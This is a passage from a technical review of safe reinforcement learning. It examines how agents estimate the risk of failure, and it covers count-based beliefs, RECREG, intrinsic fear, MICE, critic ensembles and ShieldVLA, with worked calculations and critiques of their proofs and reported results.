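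On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the method achieved the best possible performance with two discrete actions, while most of the offline methods it was compared with failed or were unstable. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy fitted to a dataset, it became too cautious and performed poorly, which Lim and colleagues attribute to errors in the fitted policy. Both tasks are small and have well-known solutions, so a safe behaviour policy is easy to provide. In a less familiar environment, someone would first have to find out which behaviour is safe.

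### Starting from beliefs about the environment

Mitta and colleagues use prior knowledge more flexibly. Their agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, but it doesn't know how likely each action is to lead there. For every action, it keeps a count for each possible next state. The counts start at values that express prior beliefs, and the agent adds 1 to a count whenever that next state occurs. It estimates the probability of each next state by dividing that state's count by the action's total. A larger total means a more certain estimate, because a few new observations hardly change large counts.

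From these probabilities, the agent calculates the risk of entering an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming that it takes the safest actions after the first one. It also approximates the variance V of its belief about this risk. The cautious estimate is

mean risk + √( V × C / (1 − C) )

where C is the confidence the agent requires. By Cantelli's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance, the true risk is below this value with probability at least C, if the approximations and beliefs are right.

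Suppose one of the neighbouring squares is unsafe, and its count is 1 out of 100. The mean risk of moving there is 1%, with a standard deviation of about 1%. With C = 0.8, the cautious estimate is 1% + 2 × 1% = 3%. After 900 more moves that never end on that square, the count is 1 out of 1,000 and the estimate falls to about 0.3%, so the agent has become less cautious without failing.

The agent may take any action whose cautious risk estimate is below a limit, and it chooses among these by their Q-values. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk. The required confidence C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so eventually only the mean risk matters.

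The main test was a narrow bridge on a 20 by 20 grid, where the agent slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The table shows averages over ten runs for the version with five actions.

| Starting belief | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
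| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.003 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

The weakly informative belief led to fewer failures than the accurate one at the same limit, probably because it was pessimistic. Its counts of 12 for the intended square and 1 for each of the other four imply a 25% chance of slipping, so the agent kept further from the edge.

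A strict risk limit helps only if the agent's initial belief is informative enough to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. With the uninformative belief, the agent failed in 28% of episodes under the stricter limit, compared with 11% under the looser one. At first it rated every action near the edge as too risky, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, it rated that action the safest and chose it on every later visit. In one square, the first action it picked was "stay", and it stayed there until it slipped off.

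Ordinary Q-learning is a weak comparison because it doesn't use the information about nearby unsafe squares. Mitta and colleagues also prove that their risk estimates converge, provided that the agent visits every reachable state and action infinitely often. Good beliefs reduce the number of failures during learning, but they don't remove that condition.

### When one failure is enough

The agent in the earlier calculation needs 100 failures because it has to measure a probability. If the limit is zero, it doesn't need that measurement, because a single failure proves that the action's risk is positive. The agent can then rule out the action for good.

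Under a simple rule, the agent marks an action as dangerous when it leads to a failure or to a state where every action is already marked. This is Heger's worst-case update applied to a cost of 0 or 1, with every table entry starting at 0. If the agent avoids marked actions whenever it can and starts each episode in a state from which it can stay safe, it marks at least one new action in every episode that ends in failure. It therefore can't fail more times than the table has entries. With 400 states and 5 actions, the limit is 2,000 failures, however long the agent learns.

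Like Heger's update, the rule doesn't account for how likely a failure is, so if every action can fail, it eventually marks them all as dangerous. A false alarm from a faulty sensor would also permanently rule out a safe action.

### What RECREG guarantees during training

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG overrides risky actions with a backup policy but allows a small positive risk. A task table that learns the reward proposes each action, and the agent checks the risk of taking that action once and then following the backup policy. In Recovery RL, the critic instead estimates the risk of the agent's actual mixture of task and recovery actions. That risk can be higher, so RECREG can permit more actions.

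The task table gives a rejected action a value of 0, so the agent learns to stop proposing it. This depends on rewards never being negative, which Goodall and Belardinelli assume. If rewards were negative, the rejected actions would look best.

To keep small risks from adding up, each step has its own limit, and the limits sum to at most the total permitted risk. Goodall and Belardinelli claim that the probability of failure stays within the total whatever the task table contains, as long as the backup policy's risk at the start is below the total. Most of the argument is sound. The agent follows the backup policy between permitted actions, so after each permitted action, the chance of failing before the next one is at most that step's limit.

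However, the sum leaves out any failures before the first permitted action. Suppose the total is 0.1, split into limits of 0.05 for each of two steps. In the first state, the agent must take the only available action, which fails with probability 0.09, and the backup policy is safe afterwards. In the second step, the rule permits a gamble that fails with probability 0.045. The overall risk is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.045, or about 0.13, which is above the total of 0.1. The guarantee holds if the backup policy's initial risk plus all the step limits is no more than the total.

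How early this protection begins depends on what the agent knows. RECREG has three modes:

- If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate every risk in advance, and the protection applies from the first step. It only has to learn the reward.
- If it estimates the probabilities, the guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every state and action. The bound grows with the number of states and with the square of the horizon divided by the permitted error. For 400 states, 10 steps and an error of 0.01, it is 400 million visits per action, before a constant and a logarithmic factor.
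- If it learns the risk directly from experience, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

In the last two modes, the agent therefore has to take dangerous actions before it has a guarantee against them. Blocking actions also affects what it learns. If the agent underestimates an action's risk, it keeps taking the action and eventually corrects the estimate by failing, but if it mistakenly puts the risk above the limit, it stops proposing the action and may never discover the error. Starting all risk estimates low allows early failures, while starting them high may block safe actions permanently.

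Goodall and Belardinelli report that the learned versions reached the required level of safety in almost all of their small test environments, while other methods were less consistent. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't show how many failures occurred earlier.

They also compared the version that knows the probabilities with ProbShield, another method that needs this knowledge.

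| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: return, safety | ProbShield: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00, 1.000 | 0.93, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four. Each method fell short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported margin of error.

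### Forgetting dangers that the agent avoids

An agent that uses a neural network can learn to avoid failure and later repeat its old mistakes, as Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. As the agent improves, it stops visiting dangerous states, and they make up less and less of the training data. In a network, unlike in a table, training on some states changes the estimates for others, so the estimates for dangerous states drift until the agent visits those states again.

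Storing old experiences delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the memory holds the last million steps, a failure disappears from it after a million safe steps. Even with unlimited memory, if 1,000 of 10 million stored steps were failures, a failure would appear in only about one of every 300 training batches of 32 steps. A large penalty for failure doesn't help once the failures have left the memory.

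Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which a player walks on a hill, earns more reward higher up and dies by stepping off the edge. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right.

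Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. The agent stores the states just before each catastrophe in one memory and safe states in another, and trains the second network on equal numbers from both. It never discards the dangerous states, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. The Q-learning target then becomes

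r + max_b Q(s′, b) − λ F(s′)

where F is the predicted danger and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. Agents with intrinsic fear also balanced a pole much better than the ordinary network when the danger zone covered the last 20 steps before a failure. A zone of 5 steps failed in some runs because by then it was too late to save the pole. Replaying catastrophes more often didn't help on its own, so Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone as well as the memory of catastrophes.

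The agent earned more in both Atari games, Asteroids and Seaquest. It died less often in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest.

A designer can't treat the score F as a probability of failure and compare it with a limit, because F is trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. If 1% of the agent's states are dangerous, this multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state that precedes a catastrophe 1% of the time gets a score of about 50%. The penalty can also reduce reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most λ times the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. If that probability is 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 with λ = 0.5, but could be as much as 0.8 with λ = 40, the value they used on the hill.

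Separate memories are still in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of steps. They store unsafe samples separately and include a fixed share of them in every batch so that the critic doesn't forget rare failures as the robot improves. The robot fell less often under disturbances than robots trained with standard methods, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the rest of the system.

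*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) finds that agents trained with current safe learning methods forget a lot when the environment changes. Replaying old experience reduced forgetting but led to higher safety costs and the lowest final reward. Protecting the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks and adding a safety penalty gave the lowest safety costs and little forgetting, but also less reward. Actions that once led to failure may become safe as the environment changes, and an agent that never discards old memories can keep avoiding them.

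## How accurate are risk estimates learned by neural networks?

A neural network's risk estimates share weights, so some error always remains, whereas the errors in a table of estimates shrink as the agent gathers experience. Even if the network's errors average zero over all actions, the estimates the agent relies on tend to be too low.

### Why the estimates come out too low

The minimum-risk update uses the smallest estimate in the next state, so it can underestimate risk when the estimates contain errors. Suppose four actions all have a true risk of 0.10, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The smallest of the four estimates averages about 0.05. With 20 actions, it would average less than 0.01.

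The update passes this mistake back to earlier states. If the state one step earlier also offers four equivalent actions, with new errors of the same size, its smallest risk estimate averages about 0, as if there were no danger. Taking the maximum in ordinary Q-learning makes reward estimates too high for the same reason.

Even without a minimum in the update, the critic can also underestimate the risk of the actions that the agent takes. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.10, and a reward-seeking agent has four actions, each with a true risk of 0.15. With the same errors as before, each action has a 16% chance of an estimate below the limit, so at least one action qualifies in half of such states. The actions that qualify have an average estimate of about 0.07, less than half their true risk, even though the critic is unbiased over all four actions.

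Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that such underestimates cause many of the violations seen during training. They tested two established methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far the policy can change in each round, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty on cost with a feedback controller. For each, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments, though the results appear only as graphs.

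The second effect is the more likely explanation because neither method takes a minimum over actions in its learning target. Estimates that start near zero would also be too low until training raised them to the true costs, and the comparison doesn't separate this cause from the others.

### Adding a remembered cost

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, called MICE, raises the estimates near places where the agent recently incurred a cost. The agent stores these states in a memory. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes a similarity of

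0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

for each. The remembered cost m is the square root of the sum of these similarities. If all ten stored states are identical to the current one, m is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is about 0.1. A fixed random projection first compresses the states so that the distances are cheap to calculate, and the agent rescales the result.

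The learning target is then

c + β m + γ Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the estimated future cost and β sets the strength of the correction. The agent compares its estimate with the discounted cost on recent trajectories. It raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers it if the estimate was too high.

Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but only for a lookup table with a discount factor below 1 and infinitely many visits to every state and action. In the proof, they also multiply β by γ^n at the nth update so that the remembered cost fades out. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.00004 after 1,000 updates. This is harmless in a table because the errors fade too, but in a network the errors can outlast the correction.

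They also bound the expected cost after each policy change. With their settings, the bound is the limit of 25, minus the expected total of the remembered costs, plus about 1,400 times a number that measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any one state. Even if that number is only 0.1, the last term is 140, so the bound is too loose to show that a policy meets the limit.

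The experiments are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues compared MICE with other methods on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, training each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds. MICE violated the limits less than the other methods and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its estimates also ended up close to the measured costs.

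Replacing the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. Raising every estimate equally therefore works less well than raising those near known dangers.

### Taking the highest of several critics

A more common correction is to train several critics and use the highest risk estimate for each action. In the example with four actions of risk 0.10, using the higher estimate from two independent critics raises the average minimum from about 0.05 to 0.086. Using four critics raises it to about 0.116, which is slightly too high. With only one action, the highest of four critics' estimates averages 0.15, so the right number of critics depends on how many actions the agent compares.

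These figures assume that the critics' errors are independent. If all the critics have the same error, taking the highest estimate changes nothing. Critics trained on the same data often share errors, especially about situations missing from the data. Gao and colleagues tested using the higher of two critics' estimates on two navigation tasks, and found that this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

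*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest estimate from four critics. Its agent adapts to a new task by taking its recent history as input, without changing any network weights. At each step, the agent compares the predicted future cost of each candidate action with the remaining cost budget. An action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget becomes less likely by a factor of e^(−excess).

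The deployed rule also loosens the budget, multiplying what remains by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the predictions. Both the high estimates and the generous limit are deliberate, and the designers set the balance between them by hand.

Kwon and colleagues checked how often an estimate was at least as high as the observed cost of the step plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They checked both the average and the highest of the four critics' estimates. The shortfall is the mean amount by which estimates fell below this level, and its units differ between tasks.

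| Task | Steps that pass: average critic | Steps that pass: highest critic | Shortfall: average critic | Shortfall: highest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| Half-cheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Using the highest critic's estimate did better on three tasks and worse on two. It raises the estimates for both the current and next states, so they can remain just as inconsistent with each other. The check also compares estimates mostly with other estimates, so it is a weak measure of how close any of them is to the true cost.

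Kwon and colleagues prove that in one step, the margin between the budget and the predicted cost can shrink by at most the critic's inconsistency plus a term for errors in predicting the next state. These errors add up over an episode, and choosing actions other than the one with the lowest predicted cost adds a further term. The bound therefore weakens with every step, and they do not claim that it certifies safety.

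Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed an earlier correction, the conservative safety critic, in 2021. Besides fitting the critic to the usual targets, training raises its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. This directly counters the second effect, because the critic is most likely to underestimate the risk of the actions the policy would choose.

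A designer can also keep the estimates as they are and use a wider safety margin. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a critic whose value is positive in safe states and negative in states where failure is unavoidable. A safety filter uses this critic to override an agent's proposed action when the critic's value for it is too low. In theory, the filter should intervene at 0. For a simulated car with a learned critic, they raised the threshold to 67.38 after trying different settings. With that threshold, the filter earned the highest average return among the methods that had no violations.

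### What too much caution costs

Overcorrecting makes the agent give up reward. If the limit is 0.10 and an action's true risk is 0.07, the highest estimate from four critics with the errors described earlier averages about 0.12, so the agent usually rejects a permissible action.

On the half-cheetah task, the agent built by Kwon and colleagues had an 81% lower average cost than the same kind of agent without the budget check (0.35 compared with 1.84), but its average return was also 39% lower (154 compared with 253). On the ant task, cost was 74% lower and return was 31% higher.

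Kwon and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah agent was too cautious because its network predicted next states less accurately than in the other tasks. The link is indirect, since the agent uses those predictions to train the representation that the critics take as input, not to choose actions. With only five tasks, other explanations are hard to rule out.

### Why the table proofs do not carry over

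A network's risk estimates may never settle, which is worse than settling on values that are too high or too low. This can happen even with a single weight, w. Suppose the estimated risk is w in state A and 2w in state B. A always leads to B, and B always leads to a harmless end, so the correct estimates are both 0, which w = 0 gives exactly.

Suppose the agent updates only A, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so each update changes the weight to

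w + 0.1 (1.98w − w) = 1.098w

An estimate that starts at 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 updates, although nothing dangerous happened. If the estimates were stored in a table, A's would move towards B's and stop. Here, raising A's estimate raises B's by twice as much, so the gap between them keeps growing.

Updating B reduces the weight, because B's target is 0. B's estimate depends on the weight twice as strongly as A's does, so one update multiplies w by 0.6. The weight therefore shrinks to 0 if the agent updates A and B equally often, but grows without limit if the data contain six updates of A for each update of B.

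The failure requires three conditions together: estimates that share weights, targets built from other estimates, and data that don't match how often the policy visits each state. It occurs in a well-known example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, even though the correct values can be represented exactly there too. Safe learning often meets all three conditions. Agents store old experience, and the separate memories used to keep them from forgetting rare failures change the mix of states by design.

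Engineers usually compute the targets from a delayed copy of the network, which slows such feedback but would not prevent it in this example. If the agent trains only on A until the estimate matches its target, then refreshes the copy, the weight is multiplied by 1.98 at each refresh. Forcing the output to lie between 0 and 1 keeps the estimate from growing without limit, but the estimate could then get stuck at 1.

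Even without divergence, small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose the network misses the exact target by at most 0.01 in every round. For a discounted table, the usual argument bounds the final error by 0.01 / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 1, which is uninformative for a probability because probabilities already lie between 0 and 1. Without a discount, the bound is 0.01 times the largest expected number of steps that any policy can make the episode last, which is also 1 if that number is 100. If a harmless loop lets a policy continue forever, the argument gives no bound.

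Some convergence results still hold with linear approximation, where the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. For example, Tamar and colleagues' method for learning the variance of a return still converges. The same theory covers the undiscounted risk of a fixed policy, if every episode ends under that policy and the policy also collects the data. The risk estimates then converge, but the features limit how close they get to the true probabilities.

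The guarantees are weaker when the agent also chooses actions. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge* that the weights end up in a bounded region if the agent explores with a suitable softmax policy based on the same estimates. The theorem requires a discount and doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate. It would apply to risk estimates learned by an agent that practises only avoiding danger, since its behaviour is then based on those estimates, but not to risk estimates learned from the experience of an agent that seeks reward. Neither result covers a network that learns its own features.

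### A safety critic for robots that follow instructions

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) attempts to train a safety critic on a much larger scale. It uses the critic during further training to improve the safety of vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The critic estimates a safety margin, which is positive when the robot can still avoid a violation and negative when it can't.

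The critic's target is a weighted average of the present margin, with weight 1 − γ, and the smaller of that margin and the future estimate, with weight γ. The critic therefore tracks the smallest margin over time rather than a sum of margins. The proof that this update is a contraction resembles the one for ordinary Q-learning. When the update is applied to two tables of estimates, the present margin is the same for both, taking the smaller of it and each future estimate never enlarges the difference between them, and the discount factor γ shrinks that difference.

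This covers exact updates of a table. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that it doesn't carry over cleanly to a network trained on finite data, and describe their safety claims as empirical. The training rule also differs from the operator in three other ways:

- The operator assumes the best next action. With continuous movements, the rule uses the current policy's action, so the critic judges what this policy would do.
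- The operator averages over next states before it takes the smaller value, while the rule takes the smaller value for each sampled state. If the present margin is 1 and the next estimate is equally likely to be 3 or −1, the first order gives 1 and the second gives 0. In random environments, the rule is more cautious.
- As printed, the rule multiplies the margin in a final state by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a collision with a margin of −1 that ends the episode would count as only −0.01, which makes it look far less serious.

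The margins are also estimates. A second network scores each camera image on five things, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A logistic regression then converts the weighted total of these scores into a margin. The regression is fitted to labels for whether anything unsafe happened during the episode. Every image in an episode gets the same label, including those from long before an accident.

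The learned risk signal is weak where it matters most. On images from shortly before contact in a wheeled-robot task, the best version had a 0.608 probability of ranking a randomly chosen dangerous image as more dangerous than a safe one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

On training data where the critic's estimate is above a threshold, the policy then learns only from reward, and on the rest it learns only to raise the estimate. The robot doesn't need the critic after training. Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, on 200 test episodes per task. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal without any violation.

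| Simulated task | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 0.22, 2.66 | 0.32, 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.34, 14.6 | 0.54, 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.59, 1.82 | 0.68, 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.34, 8.98 | 0.49, 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.34, 13.4 | 0.45, 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in all five tasks. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but these figures give 47% when averaged over tasks and 55% when the costs are added together. A third method had a lower cost in household navigation, 1.22, but succeeded in only 24% of episodes.

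On the wheeled robot, penalizing risk with the same critic gave a cost of 7.80 and a success rate of 0.33. The critic therefore seems to produce most of the reduction in cost, while dividing the data accounts for nearly all of the gain in success.

In the car task, giving the critic the true margins instead of the image scores reduced the cost only from 1.30 to 1.13, so the scores explain little of the remaining danger there. In the same task, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 with the critic held fixed reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, with almost no loss of success. An exact critic would need no such buffer, so the safe boundary in this one was evidently some way above 0.

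### Comparing predictions with failures

A risk estimate is calibrated if failures happen as often as it predicts. To check this, a designer can collect all the decisions with a predicted risk near 10%, let each episode run to its end and count the failures. Out of 1,000 independent episodes, about 100 should fail, though chance could easily move the count to anywhere between about 80 and 120. If 150 fail, the critic's estimates are too low. The designer then repeats the check at other risk levels.

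A test of a critic's accuracy has to measure the same quantity the critic estimates. A minimum-risk critic estimates the risk of failure if the agent behaves as safely as possible after the first action, so the agent must behave that way in the test. For a discounted critic, a failure after T steps should count as γ^T. A safety margin isn't a probability, and a designer can only check whether its sign correctly separates states where failure is avoidable from those where it isn't.

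The test must also use the actions the agent actually takes. In the earlier example, where four actions each had a true risk of 0.15, a check on randomly chosen actions would show no bias, even though the actions that passed the limit had an average estimate of 0.07.

Gao and colleagues come close to this kind of test by using 1,000 episodes of the current policy for each estimate. They report the difference between estimated and true cost, which shows overall bias but not whether the critic is accurate at each level of risk. Pan and colleagues plotted predicted against true probabilities of success, but on a small grid. ShieldVLA's calibration step adjusts the image scores before the critic learns from them, but does not check the critic's own predictions.

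For simple systems, the designer can calculate the true safe region. Sue and colleagues did so for an object that slides along a line with limited acceleration. The region that their critic rated as safe lay entirely within the true one, so its estimates were conservative for this system. For the car, they instead counted violations in 100 episodes per run. A run with no violations shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%.
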